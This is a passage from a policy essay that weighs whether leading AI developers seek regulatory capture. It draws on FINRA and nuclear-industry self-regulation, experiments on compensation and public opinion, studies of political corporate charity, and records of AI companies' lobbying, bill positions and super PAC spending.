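FINRA, the model for AI oversight plans from Google and others, gets most of its money from its members' regulatory fees (FINRA, *2026 Industry Snapshot*, 2026). Its predecessor, the NASD, grew out of a 1938 law that Congress passed after the stock market crash had discredited brokers. Brokers accepted rules and SEC supervision but still did much of the policing themselves.

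The NASD failed to supervise Nasdaq dealers properly in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for its poor supervision and found that dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD then added more public governors and separated its regulatory arm from the market it ran.

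InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports a different complaint from executives of small brokers, who have told the publication for years that FINRA pursues them because they lack the resources to fight back, though its enforcement fell considerably in 2025. But FINRA imposed its largest fine on Robinhood, a newcomer that had forced its established competitors to abolish commissions on share trades. Robinhood had suffered serious outages and misled customers, and it has continued to grow since the fine, which makes it harder to read the fine as harassment of a disruptive rival.

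Critics often cite the fall in FINRA's membership, from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to 3,184 in 2025. FINRA (2026) itself lists regulatory costs as a likely cause, alongside competition, the cost of technology and owners who retire without a successor. Small firms fell from 3,048 to 2,832 between 2021 and 2025, while mid-sized firms rose from 185 to 197. Either fixed compliance costs or expensive software would produce this pattern.

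ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Number of BDs Could Drop 20% in 5 Years* (2025) reported a different pattern over a slightly earlier five-year period, when the number of large firms fell by about 10 percent and the number of small ones by only 6 percent. There are only about 155 large firms, so a few mergers can change the percentage a lot. ThinkAdvisor attributes the decline to a shift toward registered investment advisers, whose number grew from about 13,500 in 2020 to more than 15,000. The SEC or the states regulate these advisers, rather than FINRA, so some firms may have left partly to escape FINRA's rules, in which case the two explanations overlap. Firms that switched still compete for the same savers, so the fall in FINRA membership exaggerates any loss of competition.

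The falling total also hides considerable turnover, with new firms joining every year (Nicholson, 2026, *Dual Registration Hits Majority Among FINRA Reps in 2026 Snapshot*). Large firms' share of all brokers rose from 81.5 to 83.7 percent in four years (Investment Executive, *U.S. brokers post strong growth*). But there is no comparable brokerage industry without a FINRA, and many industries with no such regulator have also become more concentrated, so the evidence doesn't show that FINRA entrenched the large brokers.

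FINRA does show why someone has to oversee the power to expel firms. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could put a small broker, Alpine Securities, out of business before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

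Within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, utility executives founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) so that the nuclear industry could police itself. They had realized that one badly run reactor could ruin them all, and utilities went on to cancel 97 plants. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO and pays for it.

INPO sends experienced operators to inspect each plant. Once a year, it shows the chief executives a ranking of all the plants in a closed session (Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*). A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium. Devanney attributes INPO's power to the Price–Anderson pool, which made every operator insure the others, and believes that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

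The results look impressive. In a presentation published by CSIS, INPO compared a typical plant in the 1980s with one about 30 years after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure to a sixth of its earlier level. The plant also produced 91 percent of the electricity it could in theory generate, up from 63 percent. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly account, Rees credits self-regulation with a surprising success.

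These are INPO's own figures, and they have no comparison group because every American plant joined. The government also wrote many new safety rules after Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits a strong independent regulator and the utilities' own efforts as well as INPO, even though the institute, as an industry body, had an interest in praising self-regulation.

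Changes in ownership explain part of the gain in output. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared reactors whose owners had to sell power in a competitive market with those that stayed under price regulation. Output rose by about 10 percent in the first group, as a few specialized companies bought up reactors. INPO inspected both groups, so it can't account for the difference.

The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence for INPO. Most of it came in the 1980s and early 1990s, when, according to POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, the government regulator was giving in to the industry. If POGO is right, someone else probably deserves more of the credit. But INPO also missed problems, such as the one workers discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety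 Culture* (2017) describes poor safety cultures at several plants over two decades and says that the government made many owners correct them.

Ellis, who led INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient". When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO probably helped, though nobody has measured how much, and it had the backing of a government inspector.

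INPO also succeeded partly because utilities had local monopolies for most of INPO's early history. An operator in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Illinois how to avoid a shutdown, and neither could win customers if INPO gave the other's plant a lower rating. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and either would gain if an inspector delayed the other's next model. The closest similarity between the two industries is the shared fear that a disaster at one company would lead to a legal crackdown on all of them.

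### Where protection came from

These eight cases are not a random sample. Historians remember the Civil Aeronautics Board because it was an extreme example, and advocates of self-regulation nearly always mention INPO. With so few cases, a pattern can also easily appear by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each case had some feature, that feature would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching the outcome in all eight. Someone who checked a hundred such features would find at least one perfect match about a third of the time.

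The pattern below still deserves some trust, because Ryan's work on cement had already given a reason to expect it. The airline rules and the list of rating agencies clearly protected existing companies, and the tobacco settlement did so in part. All three treated companies according to their position at a past date. Airlines kept the routes they had flown in 1938, the first rating agencies were already well known in 1975, and the exemption for cigarette makers depended on their sales in 1997 and 1998. A newcomer could not get the same terms by being equally good. Price–Anderson, workers' compensation and Alaska's dividend had no such provision. FINRA and INPO have required newcomers to meet the same standards as everyone else.

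The cases divide less clearly by whether officials had a financial interest in the incumbents. That interest mattered in tobacco, where the states lost money when small manufacturers grew, but the Civil Aeronautics Board and the SEC had no financial stake in the incumbents they regulated. Alaska depended on oil companies for most of its revenue and still raised their taxes repeatedly.

Industry funding alone does not explain which regulators kept out new competitors. The taxpayer-funded Civil Aeronautics Board kept out every would-be trunk airline for 40 years, while FINRA, funded by brokers, and INPO, funded by nuclear utilities, have not demonstrably kept out anyone. But FINRA has thousands of members, and INPO's members seldom competed with one another. None of these cases shows what a regulator would do if it depended on three companies competing for the same customers.

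## Surveys and experiments: whether compensation and corporate giving reduce demand for regulation

Alaska's votes on oil taxes could not isolate the dividend's effect on public opinion, but an experiment can measure the effect of an industry's offer by telling randomly chosen participants about it and comparing their answers with those of the other participants. This is the most direct way to test claim 2, that resistance falls because firms give something. But a payment that doesn't change voters' opinions could still reduce resistance among legislators, who write the laws, and nonprofit organizations, which supply many of the arguments for them.

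### Voluntary programs and the demand for laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists. Participants learned about voluntary environmental programs, in which companies restrain themselves without a law requiring it, and then the researchers measured how much regulation they still wanted. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that the work covered six environmental issues, and that scholars had rarely studied whether voluntary programs change what voters want.

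Relatively modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The response from activists and officials is surprising, since they know the subject and have heard company promises before. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

OpenAI's suggestion that other developers give similar stakes could therefore affect public opinion as well as competition. But the White House Accord resembles these programs more closely than a gift of shares does, because six companies promised to restrain themselves in the area a safety law would cover. A voter who hears that companies have already cut their pollution has good reason to want less regulation, because part of the problem is gone. A dividend of $5 a year doesn't make models safer, so the experiments give little reason to expect it would reduce demand for safety audits. A displacement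 fund might reduce demand for a tax to help people who lose their jobs, because both address the same harm.

A voluntary program that makes a law less likely can still benefit the public if it prevents enough harm itself. Suppose a law would prevent 100 units of harm and has a 40 percent chance of passing, so it prevents 40 on average. A voluntary program halves that chance and prevents 20 units if the law fails. The average falls to 36, which leaves the public slightly worse off. If the program prevented 30 units, the average would rise to 44, and the public would gain. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* makes the related point that self-regulation can save money, but that its benefits may be smaller than a law's and depend on companies doing what they announced.

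These experiments measure people's reactions soon after they learn about a program. In a real political fight, opponents would call the program a sham, and some participants would probably return to their earlier views.

### When an offer of money backfires

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, then asked the same people again with compensation on offer. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) summarizes the results, which the economists published in 1997. Acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0 to 27.4 percent in another survey of 206. The amount offered, which went as high as $8,700 per person, made no difference.

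The usual explanation is that money crowded out civic duty, so people who would have hosted the site for the good of the country did not want to do it for pay. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little sign of another possible explanation, that the offer made people think the site was more dangerous than they had thought.

The survey poorly predicted how the host village would vote. Voters in Wolfenschiessen, the proposed site, approved the repository in 1994 when they were offered a compensation package, but the wider canton rejected the project a year later. People who see compensation as a bribe in a questionnaire may find it more acceptable once their community has negotiated it in public.

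Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people across the United States. Annual payments neither provoked a backlash nor significantly reduced Nevadans' opposition to a repository at Yucca Mountain. Nevadans' willingness to accept it depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested strict federal standards and local control over the site instead.

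Compensation can help when people object to living near something they benefit from. In a randomized choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that people became less favorable to nuclear power when it might mean a waste repository nearby. Economic incentives reduced free-riding by people who wanted the electricity but not the waste. The dispute over data centers is similar, since many people who use AI would not want a data center next door. A company that pays for the extra load on a town's grid has a better chance of winning consent than one that sends every American a small dividend.

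The Swiss result probably exaggerates the danger of a backlash against AI companies. Half of the residents in the first survey were willing to take the waste without payment, so offering money could destroy a lot of goodwill. Few Americans are likely to feel a civic duty to accept OpenAI's position in the market. People also don't have to agree to anything to receive a dividend. The Nevada result, in which payment changed little because people distrusted the organization in charge, seems the better guide.

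### What Americans wanted before the offers

Distrust of AI companies was common well before OpenAI and Anthropic made their offers. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 64 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent of respondents worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

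Support for regulation was just as broad. In Pew's survey, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. But 62 percent of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. People who want regulation but doubt they will get it might settle for a payment or see it as proof that the companies have bought the government.

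Opinion on payments is harder to determine. In a 2017 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 percent favored a basic income for workers displaced by AI, and 80 percent of those supporters said the companies that benefit from AI should pay for it through higher taxes. The survey is nine years old, and it asked about a government program rather than a gift. Separate support for a dividend and for strict audits is also little evidence for or against claim 2, because someone can want both without agreeing to trade one for the other.

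Comparing polls from before and after an offer would not show whether the offer changed opinion either. According to Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, without any share offer. If OpenAI had announced its gift in 2024, people might have attributed the increase to the gift.

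A better test would describe OpenAI's offer to some respondents and not to others, then ask all of them about mandatory audits. A third group could hear that every large developer had made the same offer, since industry-wide participation mattered in the environmental experiments. A fourth could hear that the company wanted lighter rules in return, which would help researchers distinguish gratitude for the offer from anger at a bribe. Researchers would need about 1,550 people in each group, or 6,200 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 58 to 53 percent. A large polling organization could afford that, and a fall much smaller than five points would probably not change many votes in Congress.

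### Charity that follows committee seats

A company can also try to please a legislator by giving to charities in the legislator's district. The legislator can take some of the credit, and voters are unlikely to see the gift as lobbying. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Representative Joe Baca. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees.

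One such gift proves nothing, but Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, looked for a pattern in the grants of 324 foundations linked to large American companies between 1998 and 2014. They used lobbying reports to identify the issues each company cared about most, then counted how many of those issues fell under each representative's committees.

Companies and politicians in the same place often have the same interests, which makes it hard to tell whether a company's giving is political. Bank of America gives to charities in New York, where many of its employees live, and New York's representatives seek seats on the committee that oversees banks. The giving and the committee seats would be correlated even if the bank had no political motive. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each foundation's giving to a district with its own giving to that district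 at other times. They also removed changes that affected all foundations' gifts to the district, or all the districts a foundation gave to. This let them test whether a foundation gave more to a district when the district's representative gained influence over the business of the company behind the foundation.

A 1 percent increase in the number of relevant issues was associated with a 0.04 percent increase in charitable giving and a 0.64 percent increase in donations from the company's political action committee, which funds election campaigns. The response was at least 30 to 40 percent larger for committee leaders.

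Departures from Congress provided a second test. When a long-serving representative retires or dies, a newcomer with less valuable committee seats takes over, but the district's charities still need as much money. Corporate giving to those charities fell when the representative left and recovered as the successor gained seniority. Campaign donations followed a similar path.

For the third test, Bertrand and colleagues used politicians' financial disclosures to find nonprofits with a member of Congress on the board or in a similar position. These nonprofits were more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as others of similar size in the same state and field. This comparison is weak on its own, because larger or better-run charities might attract both politicians and donors. But a company's foundation was also more likely to support the same nonprofit in years when the politician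 sat on committees the company was lobbying, and the charity's general quality can't easily explain that pattern.

Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 6.3 percent of corporate charity is political. They divide the response of charitable giving to committee seats (0.040) by the response of campaign donations (0.637), assuming that all campaign donations are political and that political charity responds just as strongly as they do. If a committee seat raises the value of a campaign donation twice as much as it raises the value of a charitable one, the estimate doubles to 12.6 percent. Sampling error in the charity figure alone gives a range of roughly 2 to 11 percent. Companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the central estimate implies that $1.13 billion of it was political, about two and a half times what political action committees gave to candidates over a two-year election cycle.

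Most corporate charity appears unrelated to committee seats, but total giving is so large that even the small related share is a lot of money. The study doesn't show whether the money influenced legislators, because it measures what companies gave and not what legislators did in return. Continued giving wouldn't show this either, since companies might give out of habit or because a rival does. The study supports the view that firms expect legislators to respond, which is only part of claim 2.

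These results make the legal form of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund more important, because that form determines whether the fund must disclose its grants. The fund's ban on lobbying and political giving would not cover a grant to a school in a committee chair's district. If the fund paid out $3.5 billion a year and 6.3 percent of that followed committee seats, the political part would be about $220 million a year. There is no evidence that Anthropic plans such grants. Bertrand and colleagues could do their study only because corporate foundations must list their grants in public tax filings. Companies don't have to name the charities they give to directly, and neither do LLCs. The OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, has to report its grants.

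### Nonprofits that comment alongside their donors

After Congress passes a law, federal agencies write many of the detailed rules. They have to publish drafts, then invite and consider comments. An official will discount a bank's complaint that a rule is too strict, but may take the same complaint more seriously from a group that represents poor borrowers.

Companies have funded groups whose support would be useful in this way. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of pediatric dentists, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of the gift, the association began to describe the evidence as "unclear". Electric utilities gave money to local chapters of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and then asked them to help win rules that favored fossil fuels. The NAACP's national office denounced the practice.

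*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these cases were typical by matching corporate foundations' grants with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shared interests were again the main problem. A drug company's foundation may support medical research groups, but the company and the groups will both comment on health rules with or without a grant. The researchers therefore compared the same company and nonprofit across different years.

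In an average year, a given company and nonprofit had a 0.175 percent chance of commenting on the same rule. A donation in that year or the year before raised the chance by 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent. With further controls for how active each company and nonprofit was that year, the increase was 46 percent. In the strictest comparison, donations made the year after the comments were not associated with commenting on the same rule. This counts against explaining the pattern by a lasting common interest, or by companies mostly paying afterwards for comments they liked.

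The evidence that nonprofits change what they write is weaker. Using software that compares the words in two documents, Bertrand and colleagues found that a company's and a nonprofit's comments were 6.1 percent of a standard deviation more alike after a donation, a result significant only at the 10 percent level. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair of comments with a donation would be more alike than a randomly chosen pair without one about 52 times in 100. A separate measure of how negative the comments were showed no effect. That makes it unlikely that the nonprofits were using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, but the tone of their comments didn't move closer to the donors' either.

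Officials seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees also commented. When a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's explanation of the final rule was 16 percent of a standard deviation closer to that company's comment than to other companies' comments. Agencies that usually name commenters mentioned the company 33 percent more often. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency made no difference. But a company that cares a great deal about a rule might hire better lawyers and call more officials as well as ask its grantees for help, so those other efforts could explain the results. An agency can also discuss a company's argument at length when explaining a rule and still reject it in the rule itself.

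Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. Nonprofits may change their comments in exchange for money, or companies may find nonprofits that already agree with them and help those nonprofits afford to comment. The second is more innocent but can still mislead an agency. Suppose five nonprofits favor a rule and five oppose it, and few can spare staff to write a comment. If an AI company's grants allow four opponents to comment while only two supporters do, the agency will see twice as many opponents as supporters, although no nonprofit has changed its view.

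Anthropic's Claude Corps will give the company ties to many nonprofits. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, reports that 1,000 fellows trained in using Claude will spend a year with organizations around the country. One host is StriveTogether, whose network of youth organizations covers 27 states. Its chief executive said she was thrilled to receive two fellows. Most hosts will probably never comment on an AI rule. Those that do may know more about AI because of the program, but they may also hesitate to criticize the company that pays for it.

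Outside groups can react differently. Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the progressive Institute for Policy Studies, responded to the program by calling for stricter regulation of AI companies, telling Gamboa that "the fox can't guard the henhouse." An agency that hears from both StriveTogether and DeVaan could weigh their comments better if it required every organization to disclose how much money, staff time and free software it had received from the companies the rule would cover.

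## Lobbying records: what AI developers have supported and opposed

Besides funding nonprofits that comment on rules, AI developers write letters about particular bills, pay lobbyists and donate to election campaigns. Much of this is public, so readers can compare what the companies have asked for with what critics say the companies want.

### What each motive predicts

The companies may want costly rules because those would block their rivals. They may want mild rules because a mild law makes a strict one less likely. Or they may want the rules they believe are needed to prevent disasters.

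A company trying to block rivals should back expensive requirements, oppose exemptions for small developers and try to restrict open-weight models. A company trying to forestall strict rules should fight demanding bills, then praise a weaker one. It should also favor letting national law override state law (pre-emption) if the national law is weak. A company acting on conviction should support rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors.

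Any of the three motives could lead a large developer to support a transparency law that costs little to comply with, so such support is weak evidence of its motive. Developers' positions on bills that would have been expensive for the leading companies are stronger evidence.

### Four bills and a proposed slowdown

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Google and Meta objected; Elon Musk supported it |
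| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state rules | Google wanted national rules instead of a patchwork |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed before it passed | Asked the state to accept federal or European compliance instead, then welcomed the law | Meta called the signed law a positive step |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Criticized an early version, then welcomed the signed law | Welcomed the signed law | A campaign group funded by investors attacked its sponsor |
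| Joint slowdown, September 2026 | Proposed it | Agreed to similar outside scrutiny | |

SB 1047 would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train follow a safety plan, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should write such rules, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is some evidence against the theory that it wants to block rivals. The bill especially worried makers of open-weight models, such as Meta, who feared liability for what strangers did with their models. OpenAI and Google, whose best models were closed, could have gained on Meta, yet both objected. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that wants protection can still reject a rule that costs it too much, as in the entry model.

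Anthropic's role in SB 1047 is harder to classify. The company first asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to penalize developers before any harm occurred, and to rely more on liability afterwards. The legislature made many of the changes it wanted. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic may have believed in the bill but disliked parts of it, or it may have reduced the bill's burden enough to accept it.

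California's SB 53 required little of the large developers beyond the safety plans they already had. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, and in June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the bill, answered that it applied only to large ones. It would be odd for a company that wanted to burden small competitors to make Clark's complaint, although he gave up nothing by making it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version, after New York had cut the fines and moved the bill closer to SB 53. This sequence fits well with an effort to forestall stricter rules, at least for OpenAI.

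OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly on pre-emption. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. OpenAI used similar language in March 2025, when it told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed relief from state rules for companies that cooperated voluntarily with federal officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt and suggested a national transparency standard. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

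Anthropic also prefers one national standard to fifty state ones, so the dispute was largely about whether states should stop regulating before Congress had passed anything to replace their rules. None of the large developers asked for fifty different sets of paperwork, which a developer that wanted to burden its smaller rivals might have preferred.

### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an Alpena News column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, reports that Amodei wanted the major AI companies to slow down together. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with their own desks, badges and laptops, to check that it was keeping to the agreement. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and outside audits. Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement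 for evaluators.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers depends on who has to slow down. Erickson puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the leaders worked at half speed for eight months, they would make four months' progress while their followers made eight, and the lead would be gone. If everyone had to slow down equally, the leaders would stay ahead. The example exaggerates how quickly the followers would catch up, because they learn from the leaders' models and might slow down even without a rule. But a developer that offered to slow down alone, or only with its closest competitors, would risk its position.

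Competitors who agree on how fast to release products may break competition law. Amodei wrote that it would therefore help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, the companies' discussions. An antitrust exemption would go further by letting competitors coordinate in ways the law might otherwise forbid. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to delay a dangerous model also delays a product that would compete with the other companies' products. An exemption limited to named safety tests would give the companies less room to delay competing products than one covering release dates.

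### Lobbyists

OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as before, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarizes these figures, which the *Financial Times* compiled from official reports. Google spent about $6.5 million, more than the other two together, and Microsoft about $5 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) notes that by the second quarter Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia. In the third quarter Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

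These are small sums for companies of this size. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in enough revenue in less than half an hour to cover its lobbying for the first half of the year. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much the companies care. Lobbying reports also name bills and issues but not the side the client took. Some spending never appears in them because it falls below the reporting thresholds, which *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) gives as $16,000 a quarter for a company's own lobbying and $3,500 for an outside firm. Trade associations also lobby for their members. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology companies and their associations.

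### Two campaign networks on opposite sides

Much more money has gone to elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-linked groups before the 2026 midterms. The center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, treats the money as a single influence operation, but the largest groups wanted different things.

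Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group launched in August 2025 with $100 million (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that $50 million came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million, but in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he and his wife had no plans to, and that the group had become a distraction.

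OpenAI had declared ten days earlier that no outside political group represented its views. Brockman had described the gift as personal, and some of his employees announced that they would give more than $200,000 to a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance. His donation is therefore imperfect evidence of OpenAI's policy, but it is still relevant because he is the company's president and spent $25 million on its main political problem.

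The Public First network, on the other side, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that it not use the money to influence elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The condition has limited effect, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns.

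When Anthropic (2026) announced the second half of its donation in July, it wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough. It wanted governments to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and eventually be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic only wanted a mild law to head off a strict one, it is hard to explain why it asked for measures that go well beyond SB 53. Its request is compatible with both conviction and a wish to block rivals.

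In the same announcement, Anthropic supports tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. These measures fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than the audits do, because they burden Chinese developers and hardly affect Anthropic. Anthropic says its reason is national security, and it lost revenue when it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025. Still, its cheapest competition comes from Chinese open-weight models, so the measures serve both its principles and its commercial interests.

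*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on election filings, that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million (42 percent) went to one race in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Bores, who wrote a frontier AI law, and Public First's side supported him. Bores lost in June. Money from the president of one large developer and the chief executive of another went to opposing networks in this race, which would be strange if the large developers had a common plan to block rivals through regulation.

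Some of the advertising showed voters little of this dispute. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A victory for either candidate would not show that voters wanted the AI policy the candidate's backers hoped for.

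After the primaries, both networks held back. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and had $34 million left, while Public First had spent $1.1 million. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, about three-quarters were less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed. The Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, so its wording may have contributed to this result, but the networks' behavior suggests that they had noticed a similar reaction among voters. For claim 2, this implies that open political spending can increase public resistance. Bores thought that the money spent on his race had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

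Leading the Future's affiliates routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which makes it hard to tell from the filings who did the work. The Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint, but the Federal Election Commission has too few members to act on it. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal.

### What policy experts have seen

Much lobbying happens in conversations that leave no record. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues tried to learn about this lobbying through 17 interviews in January and February 2024, four of them in Europe. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

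Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One thought developers had no reason to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. The first reason no longer holds, since Anthropic and OpenAI now earn billions of dollars a quarter. The second is still reasonable for direct costs.

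A former congressional staffer suggested a more worrying motive. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to reach the same level. SB 53 can be read this way, in which case the same policy would both forestall strict rules and burden rivals.

Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of 17 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Agenda-setting includes persuading officials that rules would let China win, or steering a debate into technical details that the companies know best. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which were important, and this probably raised the counts. They asked about companies' policy goals before showing the list, so nothing prompted interviewees to think of competition, and the count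 of three who mentioned it may be too low. The sample was also small and not random, and the interviews took place before California voted on SB 1047. Most interviewees did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which again suggests that companies mostly want fewer rules. But the articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international summits, not the American state laws. Counting mechanisms also can't show that they changed any rule.

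*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper concludes that public comments alone do not appear to let companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. It measured what commenters cited, not what officials believed, and companies that can contact officials directly may not need to cite evidence in public comments.

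### The accusers and their remedies

David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI czar, has made the accusation of regulatory capture most forcefully. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after Clark published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. When Amodei proposed the joint slowdown in 2026, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law to "form a cartel". He also denied that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei had named, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks wants the companies to do safety work without a special regulatory framework. He is a venture capitalist whose firm backs start-ups, and he helped make the light-touch policy that Anthropic criticized.

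Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, warned in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing toward "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy here". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) notes that he is also a proud investor in Anthropic. An oligopoly that included Anthropic should make his shares more valuable, so in that respect he was arguing against his own interest. But he also runs an investment firm with many other technology holdings, and QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign against Leading the Future, names him as one of the people behind that group. Overall, he could stand to gain or lose financially from such an oligopoly.

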